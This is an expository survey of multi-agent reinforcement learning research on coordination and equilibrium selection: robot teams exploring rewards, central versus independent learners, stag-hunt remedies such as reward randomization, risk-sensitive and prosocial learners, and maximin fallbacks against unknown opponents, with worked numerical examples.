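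*Towards a Theoretic Understanding of DCEE* (distributed coordination of exploration and exploitation; Alfeld, Taylor and colleagues, 2010) compared these results with those of agents that knew all the rewards in advance. In tests with 10 agents and 50 rounds, the informed agents earned more with every increase in k, on both chains and complete graphs. Moving together therefore reduced the team's reward only when the agents didn't know what reward a move would bring.

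Alfeld and colleagues then ran SE-Optimistic on five physical robots, with ten trials per setting. Single movers again did better on the chain, and pairs did better on the complete graph. The result for the complete graph is less certain, because the single movers happened to start with stronger signals (574 on average, against 506 for the pairs) and so had less room to improve.

### An example with four robots

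Suppose four robots form a chain, A–B–C–D. The reward on each link is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10, so a new position brings 5 per link on average. The links currently earn 9, 2 and 8, for a total of 19. Under SE-Optimistic, a bid is the sum of the gaps between the current rewards and 10:

| Who moves | Bid | Links that change | Expected reward next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| B alone | 1 + 8 = 9 | AB, BC | 18 |
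| C alone | 8 + 2 = 10 | BC, CD | 19 |
| B and C together | 1 + 8 + 2 = 11 | all three | 15 |

A bids only 1 and D only 2. With k = 1, C moves and the team expects to stay at 19. With k = 2, B and C outbid C alone and move together, because link AB could still rise from 9 to 10. But a new value for that link would average only 5, so the team expects to lose 4.

The same thing happens in every round. The middle pair always has the highest bid, so a team with k = 2 keeps replacing all three links and averages 15, the same as if it had never moved. With k = 1, the team always keeps the better of its two outer links. After t moves from a random start, that link is the best of t + 1 draws, and the team's expected reward is

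10 + 10(t + 1)/(t + 2)

This is 16.7 after one move and 19.2 after ten. Over ten rounds, the expected total reward is 184 for the team with k = 1 and 150 for the team with k = 2.

### Explanations and remedies

Taylor and colleagues suggest two causes, and both apply in this example. A joint move changes more links, so each change may be worth less. Pairs using the bolder rules also move too readily. The results for the cautious rules support this second cause, since SE-Mean and BE-Stay earned more with k = 2 than with k = 1. In the example, no one using SE-Mean would move, because no bid would be above zero.

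But the number of links changed can't be the whole explanation. In a complete graph of four robots, a pair changes five of the six links and a single robot changes three, yet pairs did better on complete graphs in the experiments.

Alfeld and colleagues looked for an explanation in L, the largest number of agents that can move in one round. L can be larger than k because agents in different parts of the graph can move at the same time. For five agents, it takes these values:

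| k | L on a ring | L on a complete graph |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |

After s rounds, each agent can have moved at most s times, and the team can have made at most L × s moves in total. These limits determine which combinations of positions the team could have reached. Alfeld and colleagues generated random rewards for both graphs and found the best reachable combination for each value of L. Raising L from 1 to 2 improved it a lot, raising L from 2 to 3 improved it less, and the results for 4 and 5 were almost identical. Going from k = 1 to k = 2 therefore helps a lot on the complete graph, where L rises from 1 to 2, but only a little on the ring, where L rises from 2 to 3.

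This explains why pairs help less on sparse graphs, but not why they lower the reward. A higher L adds combinations without removing any, so the best one within reach can't get worse. The calculation assumes that the team can pick out the best combination without trying it. In seven rounds, two linked agents can reach 64 combinations if both may move at once and 36 if only one may, but in both cases they see just one new reward per round. The calculation also leaves out the reward lost on the way to the best combination, which is part of what the experiments measured. Alfeld and colleagues left a full explanation to later work.

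Taylor and colleagues proposed two remedies and report that they lessen the penalty. One bars joint moves with low bids, and the other reduces the estimated gain from moves with uncertain results. In the four-robot example, a minimum bid of 15 for joint moves would block the pair's bid of 11, so C would move alone and the team would avoid the expected loss of 4. A minimum that is too high would also block joint moves on dense graphs, where pairs earn more.

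*Towards an Understanding of the Value of Cooperation in uncertain world* (Wang, Sycara and Scerri, 2011) found that a team can do better with no coordination than with a little, even if communication is free. Whether a little coordination helped depended on how uncertain the agents were and what they understood about their environment at the start.

### Central and independent learners in a pursuit task

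Learning values for joint actions can also lower the reward agents earn during learning. *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (Atif, Atif and colleagues, 2026) compared independent Q-learners with central Q-learning on a grid where two predators chase two prey. In central Q-learning, each team keeps one table of values for joint actions. With five moves per agent, this table has 25 values to learn in every state, while each independent learner has 5.

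The central learners valued each of an agent's moves by averaging the table's values over all five moves its partner could make, rather than simply taking the best joint action. This treats the partner as permanently random, the assumption that hides the best action in the penalty game.

The agents trained for 200,000 episodes on each of two grids, with different speeds and with or without limits on stamina. Atif and colleagues measured how long the predators took to make two captures in the last 10,000 training episodes, when the agents still made random moves 10% of the time. Central learning did worse in both roles on both grids. Its predators took up to 18.2 more steps than independent predators, and its prey lasted up to 24.4 fewer steps than independent prey.

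Reward sharing may explain part of the difference, since the central team learned from the sum of its members' rewards. When both sides used the same method at equal speed on the 5-by-5 grid, switching independent learners to a team reward lengthened episodes by 3.3 steps, and then switching to the joint table added another 4.3. *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* (2023) similarly found that large teams can do worse than small ones because it is harder to tell which agents earned the reward.

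Capture times alone do not show whether the predators were coordinating. As Atif and colleagues warn, a method that fails to coordinate can look the same as one that is merely worse at the task. They therefore replayed the trained predators with learning switched off and checked two things:

- whether the pair gained more from hunting together than its members gained when each hunted with a random partner
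- whether the predators caught prey together, or attacked from opposite sides, more often than random predators did.

A team counted as coordinating only if it passed both tests. On the small grid, trained predators often arrived at a capture together, but usually from the same side, as they would if each were chasing the nearest prey. Only 2 of the 24 combinations of method and physical setting passed, both with independent predators, and both failed when the agents stopped making random moves. On the 8-by-8 grid, no combination passed.

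Atif and colleagues also tested central predators that did take the best joint action in their table. With faster prey and unlimited stamina on the small grid, these predators needed 23.7 steps instead of 40.8. On the larger grid, they were 6% to 15% slower than the ordinary central predators in every setting, likely because they lacked experience. On that grid, 80% to 94% of the time, the joint action they rated best was one they had never tried in that state, compared with 14% to 27% on the small grid. The table started at zero and most rewards were negative, so untried actions looked best.

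This lack of experience also made the comparison sensitive to how the code broke ties between actions of equal value. A common default is to choose the first action in the list, which here was a move to the right. When the independent learners used this default and the central learners chose at random, the independent learners finished episodes faster in five of the six settings on the larger grid. When both chose at random, the central learners finished faster in five of the six. The shared default also made teammates' moves look related, although neither version passed the coordination tests.

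These results come from a task in which one predator can capture prey alone. Central learning might do better in a task that requires two predators, but Atif and colleagues did not test one. The gap also depended on an extra training reward for getting closer to the prey or farther from the predators. Without that reward, the gap shrank to at most 1.4 steps when predators and prey had equal speed and used the same method.

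### Testing trained teams for coordination failures

A team can still miscoordinate after training, in situations it rarely met while learning. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) defines a coordination failure as a failure caused by incompatible choices, not by an agent's inability to act well by itself. The paper's method searches for starting positions where such failures are likely.

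Agents that share a reward should expect roughly the same return from the same situation. If one agent estimates a return of 100 for its best action and its partner estimates only 20 for its own, at least one estimate is probably wrong. The method adds up these differences across all pairs of agents and runs a test only if the total is in about the top 10% of starting positions. Checking a position doesn't require running the simulation.

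Gross and colleagues counted an episode as a failure if its reward fell in roughly the lowest 5% of rewards from randomly chosen starting positions. In one task, a "speaker" that cannot move has to guide a "listener" to a landmark. For agents with separate networks, a search for bad starting positions found failures in 10.8% of episodes. When the search ran episodes only from positions where the agents disagreed, the rate rose to 22.7% (1,008 failures in 4,444 episodes). Random testing found 1,250 failures in 25,000 episodes.

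The method was less useful in other tasks. It made no difference in a game where a knight and a wizard fight zombies, because starting positions had little effect on the result. In a task where three agents sharing one network had to cover three landmarks, randomly chosen positions with large disagreements led to fewer failures than ordinary random testing (3.4% versus 5%). The method also worked poorly on some partly trained teams, whose value estimates were still unreliable, and it misses disagreements that appear only later in an episode.

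We can't tell from a low reward alone whether the agents' choices clashed or one agent acted badly, so Gross and colleagues claim only that their method finds more low-reward episodes. Replaying those episodes with one agent replaced, as Atif and colleagues did with their predators, could help separate the two causes.

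## The stag hunt: learners with an adjustable aversion to risk

Agents can coordinate perfectly and still earn less than they could, as when both players in the stag hunt choose hare. Some recent learners have an adjustable aversion to risk that influences which of the game's two equilibria they reach.

### How sure of its partner an agent must be

These are the payoffs to one agent, where a > b ≥ d > c:

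| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Agent hunts stag | a | c |
| Agent hunts hare | b | d |

A hare hunter always gets at least d. The stag equilibrium is payoff-dominant, meaning that every agent gets a higher payoff there than in the other equilibrium. In a symmetric game like this one, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action has the higher expected payoff against a partner who is equally likely to choose either action.

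Suppose an agent believes that its partner will hunt stag with probability p. Hunting stag then pays pa + (1 − p)c on average, and hunting hare pays pb + (1 − p)d. Stag is the better choice if

p > (d − c) / ((a − b) + (d − c))

Here d − c is the loss from hunting stag beside a hare hunter, and a − b is the gain from joining a stag hunter. Hare is risk-dominant when the threshold is above one half. *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2021) uses a = 4, b = 3, d = 1 and c = −10, which puts the threshold at 11/12, or about 92%. Lowering c pushes the threshold toward 1, even though no one receives c at either equilibrium.

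### Why ordinary learners rarely find the stag

Tang and colleagues studied policy-gradient learners, which adjust the probabilities of their actions to raise their expected reward. If Agent 2 hunts stag with probability θ₂, the derivative of Agent 1's expected reward with respect to its own probability of hunting stag is 12θ₂ − 11. Each agent therefore becomes more likely to hunt stag only while the other's probability of doing so is above 11/12.

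The theorem that Tang and colleagues proved assumes that a − b = ε(d − c) for some ε between 0 and 1, and that each agent's starting probability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The chance of reaching the stag equilibrium is then at most

(2ε + ε²) / (1 + 2ε + ε²)

With the payoffs above, ε is 1/11 and the limit is 23/144, or 16%. This is the chance that at least one agent's starting probability is above 11/12, which is necessary for reaching the stag but not sufficient. If both agents learn at the same rate in small steps, they reach the stag only when their starting probabilities add up to more than 11/6, which happens in 1 of 72 random starts, or 1.4%.

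Tang and colleagues also ran PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, with c set to −5, −20, −50 and −100. In ten runs per setting, the agents rarely reached the stag equilibrium, and did so less often as the penalty grew.

### Training on altered rewards

The remedy that Tang and colleagues propose, reward randomization, changes the game during training:

1. Draw several sets of payoffs at random.
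2. Train a separate pair of agents on each set.
3. Test every pair in the original game and keep the best one.
4. If necessary, continue training that pair in the original game.

Their second theorem gives a lower bound of 1 − 0.6ᴺ on the chance of finding the stag equilibrium in N draws, however large the original penalty, when payoffs are drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The proof counts a draw as a success if both agents initially move toward stag. But some of these draws reward an agent for doing the opposite of its partner, so the two later move apart. For agents that learn in small, equal steps, the success rate per draw is 3 in 8, slightly below the 4 in 10 that the theorem implies. The chance that at least one of ten draws succeeds is still about 99%.

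In a ten-round version with c = −50, two hare hunters together earn 20 per episode, and two reliable stag hunters earn 80. With ordinary training, the pair's joint reward ended at 20. A pair trained with a reward of 4 for hunting stag together and nothing for any other outcome earned 74.8 when tested in the original game. One mismatch in every ten episodes would cause about this shortfall from 80.

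The method also worked in larger games. In a grid game called Monster-Hunt, two agents earn 5 each for catching a monster together, lose 2 for meeting it alone, and earn 2 for eating an apple. One of the most useful altered rewards gave agents 2 for meeting the monster alone and nothing for apples. After further training on the original rewards, the agents sought each other out, then hunted the monster together. Six other methods, including several designed to improve exploration, ended with lower rewards.

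These scores describe finished policies. During training, an altered reward can hide a penalty from the learner without preventing the event that caused it, so a robot that trains this way on real equipment still gets damaged. Testing the candidate policies can also lose a lot of reward. In the ten-round game, two of the four altered rewards produced pairs that scored −470 and −453 under the original reward. One test episode of each pair would leave a team about 960 points behind a team that had hunted hare, and the stag pair would need 18 episodes to make up the difference.

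### A learner with a setting for risk

Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, leave the game's rewards alone and change how agents value uncertain ones. Instead of averaging the possible payoffs, an agent values an action at

−(1/τ) × log E[exp(−τ × payoff)]

where E is the average over what the partner might do. As τ approaches 0, this becomes the ordinary average. As τ grows, bad outcomes count for more, until only the worst one matters. An equivalent description is that the agent plans against an imagined opponent who can make the partner's behavior less favorable, but pays a price for straying from how the partner really behaves.

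In their stag hunt, hunting stag together pays 4, hunting it alone pays 0, and hunting hare pays 2 whatever the partner does. An agent with risk aversion τ will hunt stag only if it believes the probability that its partner will too is at least 1/(1 + e^(−2τ)). This threshold is 50% for a risk-neutral agent, 73% at τ = 0.5 and 88% at τ = 1.

The agents also choose with some randomness, following the Boltzmann rule with a fixed temperature. When each agent's random choice is a response to the other's in this sense, the pair is at a risk-sensitive quantal response equilibrium. In every episode, the algorithm, RQRE-OVI, does the following:

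1. It works backward from the last step and estimates the value of each joint action by regression on past experience.
2. It adds a bonus to joint actions in situations the agents have rarely met, so that they try them.
3. It treats the values in each state as a small matrix game and solves that game for its risk-sensitive equilibrium, which provides the policy for that step and the values for the step before.
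4. The agents play the episode with these policies.

A common alternative is to solve the small games for an ordinary Nash equilibrium, but when a game has several, a tiny error in the estimated payoffs can switch the solution from one to another. Gonzales and colleagues prove that their equilibrium moves only in proportion to the error. Their result requires the equilibrium to be unique, which can require agents to act very randomly. With the payoffs above, risk-neutral agents have a unique equilibrium in the one-shot game only if the temperature is at least 1, and in that equilibrium they choose stag and hare with equal probability.

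### What the guarantee covers

The main theorem limits the regret over K episodes to about

L × B × √(K d³ H³) + K × H × (approximation errors)

Here H is the number of steps per episode, d is the number of features that describe a situation, B is the largest possible value, and L measures how strongly changes in future value carry back to earlier steps. The theorem assumes that rewards and transitions are linear in those features. If the approximations were exact, the second term would be zero and the average regret per episode would shrink toward zero.

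This theorem defines regret unusually, as the most that any one agent could gain by changing its own policy, after adjusting for risk and randomness. A team at the hare equilibrium has no regret, even if it would earn far more by hunting stags. The bound therefore doesn't favor either equilibrium, and it doesn't limit how much reward the agents lose while learning.

The regret bound is also far too loose to explain the experiments. The stag hunt used 200 features (d) and 75 steps per episode (H). Ignoring constants, the bound's first term drops below the largest possible regret only after d³H³ episodes, or about 3.4 trillion, while the agents trained for 5,000.

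### The dynamic stag hunt

In the experiment, two agents move on a 9-by-9 grid. Hares are next to the starting points and stags are in the corners. An agent picks up an animal by walking over it. When the agents meet and both are carrying animals, either can trigger the payoff. Both then return to a starting point with nothing, so they can complete several hunts in an episode.

The less risk-averse teams learned to hunt stag and reached team returns of about 60, while the strongly risk-averse teams settled on hare and reached about 20. These figures are moving averages over training episodes, so they reflect what the agents earned late in learning. Each setting had only one training run.

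The paper's formulas and its experiments use τ in opposite directions. In the formulas, a higher τ means more aversion to risk, but in the experiments the teams at about 60 had a τ of 0.5 or more and the hare hunters had a τ of 0.05 or less. The results would make sense if the τ in the experiments were the inverse of that in the formulas.

Gonzales and colleagues call hare the risk-dominant choice, but with these payoffs the threshold is exactly one half, so neither equilibrium is risk-dominant in the matrix. The longer walk to the corners may make stag riskier in the full game. Risk-neutral learners and learners using Nash equilibria also converged on stag, with returns between the two extremes. Stag was therefore not especially hard to find, and the strongly risk-averse teams missed it because of their risk-aversion setting.

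The difference in returns is also larger than the difference in payoffs. A stag is worth twice as much as a hare, but the stag teams' returns were three times as high. If nearly all hunts matched, the stag teams completed about 7.5 per episode and the hare teams only 5, although hares were closer. Some of the hare teams' loss may therefore be due to slow or clumsy play.

To test the robustness of finished policies, Gonzales and colleagues replaced the partner's action, with some probability at each step, by a fixed one such as always moving in the same direction. They averaged 200 test episodes for each probability. The hare hunters kept most of their reward at every probability, while the stag hunters' reward fell sharply. But the results are plotted as shares of the reward each team earned without disturbance, so a stag team can lose a larger share and still earn more. For example, a stag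 team that starts at 60 has to lose two-thirds of its reward to fall to the level of a hare team that starts at 20 and loses nothing.

Risk aversion reduced reward much less in *Overcooked*, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup. Risk-averse teams earned about as much reward as risk-neutral ones in training. When a fixed action replaced the partner's choice 30% of the time, moderately risk-averse agents kept 60% to 80% of their reward, while risk-neutral agents, agents using Nash equilibria and the least risk-averse agents kept less than 40%.

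When Gonzales and colleagues paired agents trained by different methods, moderately risk-averse cooks earned two to three times as much reward as partners trained with Nash equilibria. Both cooks receive the same reward for a delivery, so the difference must come from the smaller rewards for steps such as filling the pot. The result therefore shows that the risk-averse cooks did more of these steps, but not that their teams delivered more soup.

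### Populations with one attitude or two

*Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang, 2026) studies the effect of risk attitudes in a large population whose members meet at random. One agent at a time reconsiders its action and picks the best reply to the population's current mix of actions, apart from occasional mistakes. Agents value payoffs with the same formula as before, but with a parameter β that is positive for risk-seeking agents and negative for risk-averse ones.

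As mistakes become rare, the population spends nearly all its time in the state that takes the most mistakes to leave. A large population therefore favors stag if the threshold for hunting it, meaning how likely a player must think it is that their partner will hunt stag, is below one half. With the payoffs that Albrecht and colleagues use (a = 4, b = 3, d = 2 and c = 0), the threshold is two-thirds for risk-neutral players and drops below one half once β exceeds about 0.28. Mohammadi and colleagues prove that if one equilibrium is both the best-paying and the safest, the population selects it whatever the players' attitude to risk.

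A population with mixed attitudes to risk can do worse than one in which everyone is cautious. Mohammadi, Fong and Zhang (2026), in *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games*, used the same payoffs with a population in which 30% of agents are strongly risk-seeking and 70% are risk-averse. The risk-seeking agents hunt stag if at least 2% of the population does, and the risk-averse agents only if at least 88% does. When just the risk-seeking 30% hunt stag, neither group has a reason to switch. The average payoff is then 1.97, below the 2 that each agent would get if everyone hunted hare. Stag hunters average 1.2 and hare hunters 2.3.

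This split is also hard to leave. In a population of 100, three mistakes are enough to move from everyone hunting hare to the split, but going back takes 28, and moving from the split to everyone hunting stag takes 58.

A designer who controls some of the agents could make them more risk-seeking. Mohammadi and colleagues found that, in a population that starts risk-neutral with these payoffs, the designer must change more than a third of the agents for the population to favor stag. Changing between about 4% and a third of them splits the population and gives a worse average result than changing none, and making the changed agents even more risk-seeking doesn't help.

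These results concern the very long run and give no convergence times. With 34 of 100 agents changed, the minimum that works, the population still needs 33 mistakes to get from the split to everyone hunting stag, and 34 to return to the split. If mistakes are rare, the population could stay in the split for longer than any real system would run.

### Caring about the partner's reward

An older approach changes whose reward an agent counts. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, give an agent the reward

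(1 − α) × its own reward + α × its partner's reward

At α = 0.5, the agent weighs its own payoff and its partner's equally. In the game with c = −10, this gives it a strong reason not to abandon a partner who is hunting stag, because the partner's loss counts too. The probability it must assign to its partner hunting stag before it will do the same drops from 11/12 to 3/8. For policy-gradient learners that start at random and learn in small, equal steps, the chance that both learn to hunt stag rises from 1.4% to 25% if one agent is prosocial, and to 72% if both are.

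Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that making either agent more prosocial enlarges the set of starting beliefs that lead the agents to hunt stag. In their matrix-game experiments, one prosocial agent helped almost as much as two. A designer who controls only one agent can therefore raise that agent's own long-run reward by training it partly on its partner's reward.

The effect was weaker in some other settings. In a group of five where all the agents interacted with each other, one prosocial agent had little influence, though it had a lot of influence at the center of a star-shaped network. In a grid version of the hunt, the stag chased the nearest agent, which usually ran into it while its partner was elsewhere. One prosocial agent barely helped there because it still learned to avoid the stag.

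Sharing rewards can also teach agents unintended behavior. Tang and colleagues tested reward sharing in *Agar.io*, a game where players grow by eating smaller cells, using a version with no penalty for being eaten. With fully shared rewards, the smaller agent often waited in a corner for its partner to eat it. These agents scored 4.6, compared with 8.9 for the best policy from reward randomization. In the separate penalty game, sharing rewards changes nothing because both agents already receive the same reward.

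### When hare is worth choosing

As in the penalty game, caution makes sense if partners will remain unreliable after training. Suppose two agents in the game with c = −10 both aim for stag, but each strays to hare with probability e. Each averages 12e² − 15e + 4. When e is 1/4, this equals the payoff of 1 that each would get if both always hunted hare, so a pair that strays more often should settle for hare.

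A selfish agent gives up on the stag much earlier, because hare is the better reply once its partner strays in more than 1 of 12 hunts. At error rates between 1 in 12 and 1 in 4, each agent gains by switching to hare, but both end up worse off than if they had kept trying for the stag. Raising their aversion to risk widens this range, because they then give up at even lower error rates. Prosocial agents can make the opposite mistake and keep hunting the stag when both would do better to switch. With α = 0.5, neither switches alone until the other strays in more than 5 of 8 hunts.

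By this standard, the PPO agents that settled on hunting hare had failed to learn. Their partners were erratic only because they were still learning, and a pair trained on different rewards earned almost four times as much in the same game. Hare could still have been the better choice for a team with little time left to play, or with a discount factor so low that later gains would not make up for the early losses, as in the opt-in game.

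The case for caution is also weak in the dynamic stag hunt unless disturbances are severe. A lone stag hunter receives a reward of 0, not a penalty, so a cautious team avoids little harm while it learns. It also gives up about two-thirds of the reward it could earn with a reliable partner.

An agent that could recognize its partner's habits could adapt its policy to each partner. Tang and colleagues trained such an agent for the ten-round hunt by pairing it with a varied set of partners. With a new partner who always hunted stag, the agent hunted stag in 9.3 of 10 rounds. With one who always hunted hare, it still hunted stag in 3.6 rounds on average, and the number varied widely between runs. At a payoff of −50 for each lone hunt, those 3.6 rounds would total −180 per episode, a loss more than four times the gain from ten successful stag hunts.

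## Falling back on a guaranteed payoff against unknown players

Nearly all the agents discussed so far could gain by acting together, but an agent facing unknown players can't assume this. The others may share its aims, have different ones or profit from its losses. The agent can still work out its security level, the highest expected payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the others do. The strategy that guarantees this is called maximin because it maximises the agent's minimum expected payoff.

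Crandall and Goodrich (2005), in *Learning to Compete, Compromise, and Cooperate in Repeated General-Sum Games*, use this game, in which both players always receive the same payoff:

| | Partner plays a | Partner plays b |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays a | 2 | 0 |
| Agent plays b | 0 | 4 |

Either action alone can earn 0, so the agent has to mix them to guarantee more. If it plays a with probability p, it averages 2p against a partner who plays a, and 4(1 − p) against one who plays b. The lower of these averages is highest when they are equal, at p = 2/3, which gives a security level of 4/3. In the stag hunt, the agent doesn't need to mix, because always hunting hare gives the best guarantee.

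### Why caution makes sense with strangers

An agent often knows its own payoffs but not the other player's. *Learning to compete, coordinate, and cooperate in repeated games using reinforcement learning* (Crandall and Goodrich, 2011) shows that an agent may not be able to tell which game it is playing from its own payoffs alone. The agent earns 0.3 or 1.0 from action a, depending on what the other player does, and 0 or 0.7 from action b. Action a is better whatever the other player does, and it guarantees at least 0.3. These payoffs fit three different games, and the table shows what the agent earns in each by playing a if the other player replies in its own interest.

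| Other player's interests | Agent's payoff from a | Agent's payoff if both cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed | 0.3 | no joint gain possible |
| Shared | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Partly shared | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Playing safe costs the agent nothing in the first two games and more than half of the attainable payoff in the third.

An opponent may also exploit the way an agent learns. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. When Crandall and Goodrich paired a Q-learner with an opponent that always knew its strategy, the Q-learner kept losing because playing its highest-valued action made it predictable. An agent that tosses its coin breaks even on average against any opponent, even one who always shows heads.

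### Counting losses instead of rounds

An agent that doesn't know the payoffs can't calculate its maximin strategy and has to learn it, possibly from an opponent who knows the game. Conitzer and Sandholm (2003) argue in *BL-WoLF* that the number of rounds is a poor measure of this learning. An opponent may let the agent learn quickly if the opponent can win a lot in the meantime. An agent that never learns the game may also lose almost nothing.

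The agent plays a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. It knows what family the game belongs to, but not which member it is. Its loss in a round is its security level in the true game minus the payoff it received. A family is "guaranteed learnable with loss l" if some learning strategy ensures, for every game in the family and every opponent, that the agent loses no more than l before it knows enough to construct a maximin strategy.

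One such family is a guessing game. Both players pick a number from 1 to n, and whoever is closer to a hidden target wins 1 from the other. Only the opponent knows the target. The agent always picks the middle of the range that could still contain the target. If the agent loses, the target must be on the opponent's side, so each loss removes at least half of the range. With 1,000 numbers, the agent knows the target after at most 10 losses, though the opponent can delay this indefinitely by not winning.

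In another family, a version of matching pennies, some actions are duds that lose to any good action. If both players choose good actions or both choose duds, the opponent wins when their actions are identical and the agent wins when they differ. The agent doesn't know which actions are duds. It could happen to pick the same action as its opponent in every round, in which case it would always lose and learn nothing. No strategy can rule this out, so the family is not guaranteed learnable.

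The expected loss is still limited if the agent picks at random among all the actions it hasn't yet identified as duds. The opponent can gain an advantage only by playing good actions, and whenever a good action beats a dud, the agent identifies that dud. Conitzer and Sandholm show that the expected loss in any round is at most the chance of identifying a dud in that round. With n duds to find, the total expected loss is therefore at most n, however long the game lasts.

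These results depend on knowing the family. *Adversarial Learning in Games with Bandit Feedback* (Ito, Luo and colleagues, 2026) drops this requirement for zero-sum games. The agent sees only its own noisy rewards and may face any opponent. The paper compares the agent's total reward with what the best single action could guarantee. If the game has a strict equilibrium in which each player uses a single action, this benchmark equals the security level, and the agent's total shortfall grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

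If the game has no equilibrium in single actions, the shortfall stays below a constant, but the benchmark is also lower. In rock-paper-scissors, any single action can lose every round, so the benchmark is the payoff from losing every round, which is the worst any agent can do.

### A limit on regret at any time

In *Performance Bounded Reinforcement Learning in Strategic Interactions*, Banerjee and Peng (2004) wanted a guarantee that holds throughout learning and applies beyond zero-sum games. They limit regret, here the gap between the agent's expected reward and that of the best fixed strategy in hindsight. Because the maximin strategy is a fixed strategy, an agent with low regret can't earn much less in total than its security level would guarantee.

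Their algorithm, ReDVaLeR, raises the probability of actions that do better than the agent's current average and lowers the others. It makes three assumptions:

- The agent's payoffs are bounded and not negative, or the agent knows them and can shift them upward.
- Agents can see one another's current action probabilities and the expected payoff of each of their own actions, and they can adjust their strategies in vanishingly small steps.
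- Each agent receives its part of one equilibrium at the start.

A parameter σ makes the agent learn faster for actions it plays less often than in that equilibrium, and slower for the rest. For an agent with |A| actions, the reward up to any time T is at least

(1 − σ)/(1 + σ) × (reward of the best fixed strategy) − log|A|/(1 + σ)

As σ approaches 0, regret is at most log|A| at any time, which is 1.1 for three actions and 2.3 for ten. These figures are for continuous time. If the agent moves in steps of size 0.01, one unit of time is 100 rounds, so a regret of 1.1 corresponds to about 110 points, not counting any error from the discrete steps. The proof also assumes that the opponents' strategies follow a fixed sequence, so it doesn't cover opponents who react to the agent.

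Banerjee and Peng also wanted agents to converge on the equilibrium when they all use ReDVaLeR. For some games, their proof of this needs σ = 1, which reduces the first term of the bound to zero and leaves no useful guarantee. In practice, σ = 0.0005 was enough for agents to converge in a version of rock-paper-scissors. Another game needed σ to be at least 1/3, and at 1/3 the bound protects only half of the best fixed strategy's reward.

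Low regret can also rule out cooperation. *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems* (Powers and Shoham, 2004) gives the example of a prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates first and then copies the other player's last action. With the paper's payoffs, an agent that always cooperates earns 3 per round, while one that always defects earns only 1 after the first round. But regret is calculated with the opponent's actions held fixed, and defecting earns 1 more than cooperating against either action. The cooperating agent's regret therefore grows by 1 every round.

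### How an agent decides to fall back

Powers and Shoham propose to judge a learning algorithm by its average payoff instead, with three requirements:

- *Targeted optimality*: against a chosen class of opponents, it earns nearly as much as the best response.
- *Compatibility*: against a copy of itself, it earns nearly as much as in some equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both players.
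- *Safety*: against anyone else, it earns at least its security level, minus a small tolerance.

Their own algorithm targets opponents who always use the same action probabilities. It assumes that the agent knows the payoffs, and works as follows:

1. The agent starts with a "bully" strategy, which pays well if the opponent gives in and plays its best response. If this earns too little, the agent may switch to a best response of its own.
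2. After a trial period, it compares the opponent's early and recent actions. If their frequencies are similar, it plays the best response to them. Otherwise, it keeps bullying if that has worked, or responds to the opponent's recent play.
3. From then on, it regularly checks its average payoff. If the average is below the security level by more than the tolerance, it plays the maximin strategy for a set number of rounds and then checks again.

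The agent doesn't need to understand an opponent to protect itself, since low payoffs alone trigger the fallback. But the guarantee applies only after a number of rounds proportional to (b/ε)³/δ, where b is the range of payoffs, ε the tolerance and δ the accepted chance of failure. With b = 4, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is 1.28 million rounds times a constant, so the guarantee offers little protection during learning. The tests also measured late performance, using the last 20,000 of 200,000 rounds. Averaged across many kinds of games, the algorithm earned more than its rivals against every opponent except itself.

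*Convergence, Targeted Optimality, and Safety in Multiagent Learning* (Chakraborty and Stone, 2010) presents CMLeS, an algorithm designed for opponents who base each action on the last few rounds. CMLeS models the opponent with several memory lengths, picks the shortest that predicts the opponent's actions well, and uses R-MAX to plan against that model. Other opponents may fit none of the models. Chakraborty and Stone discovered after publication that in this case their agent could settle on a wrong model and keep earning less than its security level.

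They corrected this by adding a periodic check like Powers and Shoham's, but with a fallback whose length depends on the shortfall. Suppose an agent with a tolerance of 0.1 has averaged 0.3 below its security level for 1,000 rounds. It has lost 300 points and needs about 2,000 rounds of maximin play to bring the average shortfall down to 0.1. The fallback spreads the 300-point loss over more rounds without recovering it. An agent that is 300 points ahead can also lose them all before the check triggers the fallback. Crandall and Goodrich similarly object that average payoffs respond too slowly when an opponent starts exploiting the agent.

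Some losses from exploration are permanent. A "grim trigger" opponent in the prisoner's dilemma cooperates until the agent defects once, then defects forever. Another opponent might instead punish the first cooperation in the same way. In *A general criterion and an algorithmic framework for learning in multi-agent systems*, Powers, Shoham and Vu (2006) point out that no agent can do its best against both, because its first move triggers punishment from one of them. They therefore require only that the agent earn the best payoff still attainable after an initial period of exploration. Chakraborty and Stone exclude such opponents from their target class.

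### When the guarantee blocks coordination

In the game with payoffs of 2 and 4, an agent that always plays its maximin strategy averages 4/3, a third of what it could earn if both players chose b. Even a cooperative partner can't raise that average, because it is the same whatever the partner does. The partner also has no reason to learn b. The agent plays a two-thirds of the time, so the partner averages 4/3 from either action (2 × 2/3 for a and 4 × 1/3 for b).

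Crandall and Goodrich agree that always playing the guaranteed strategy can be "irrational", and designed M-Qubed to try for more first. It is a Q-learner that starts by assuming that every action earns the highest possible payoff forever. One of its rules is to take the action with the highest Q-value as long as that value exceeds

security level/(1 − γ)

which is the discounted value of earning the security level forever. At γ = 0.95, the Q-values in this game start at 80 and the threshold is 26.7, so the agent has plenty of room to experiment before it falls back. Because outdated Q-values could leave the agent open to exploitation, M-Qubed has a second rule based on its average payoff, and learns from experience which rule to rely on.

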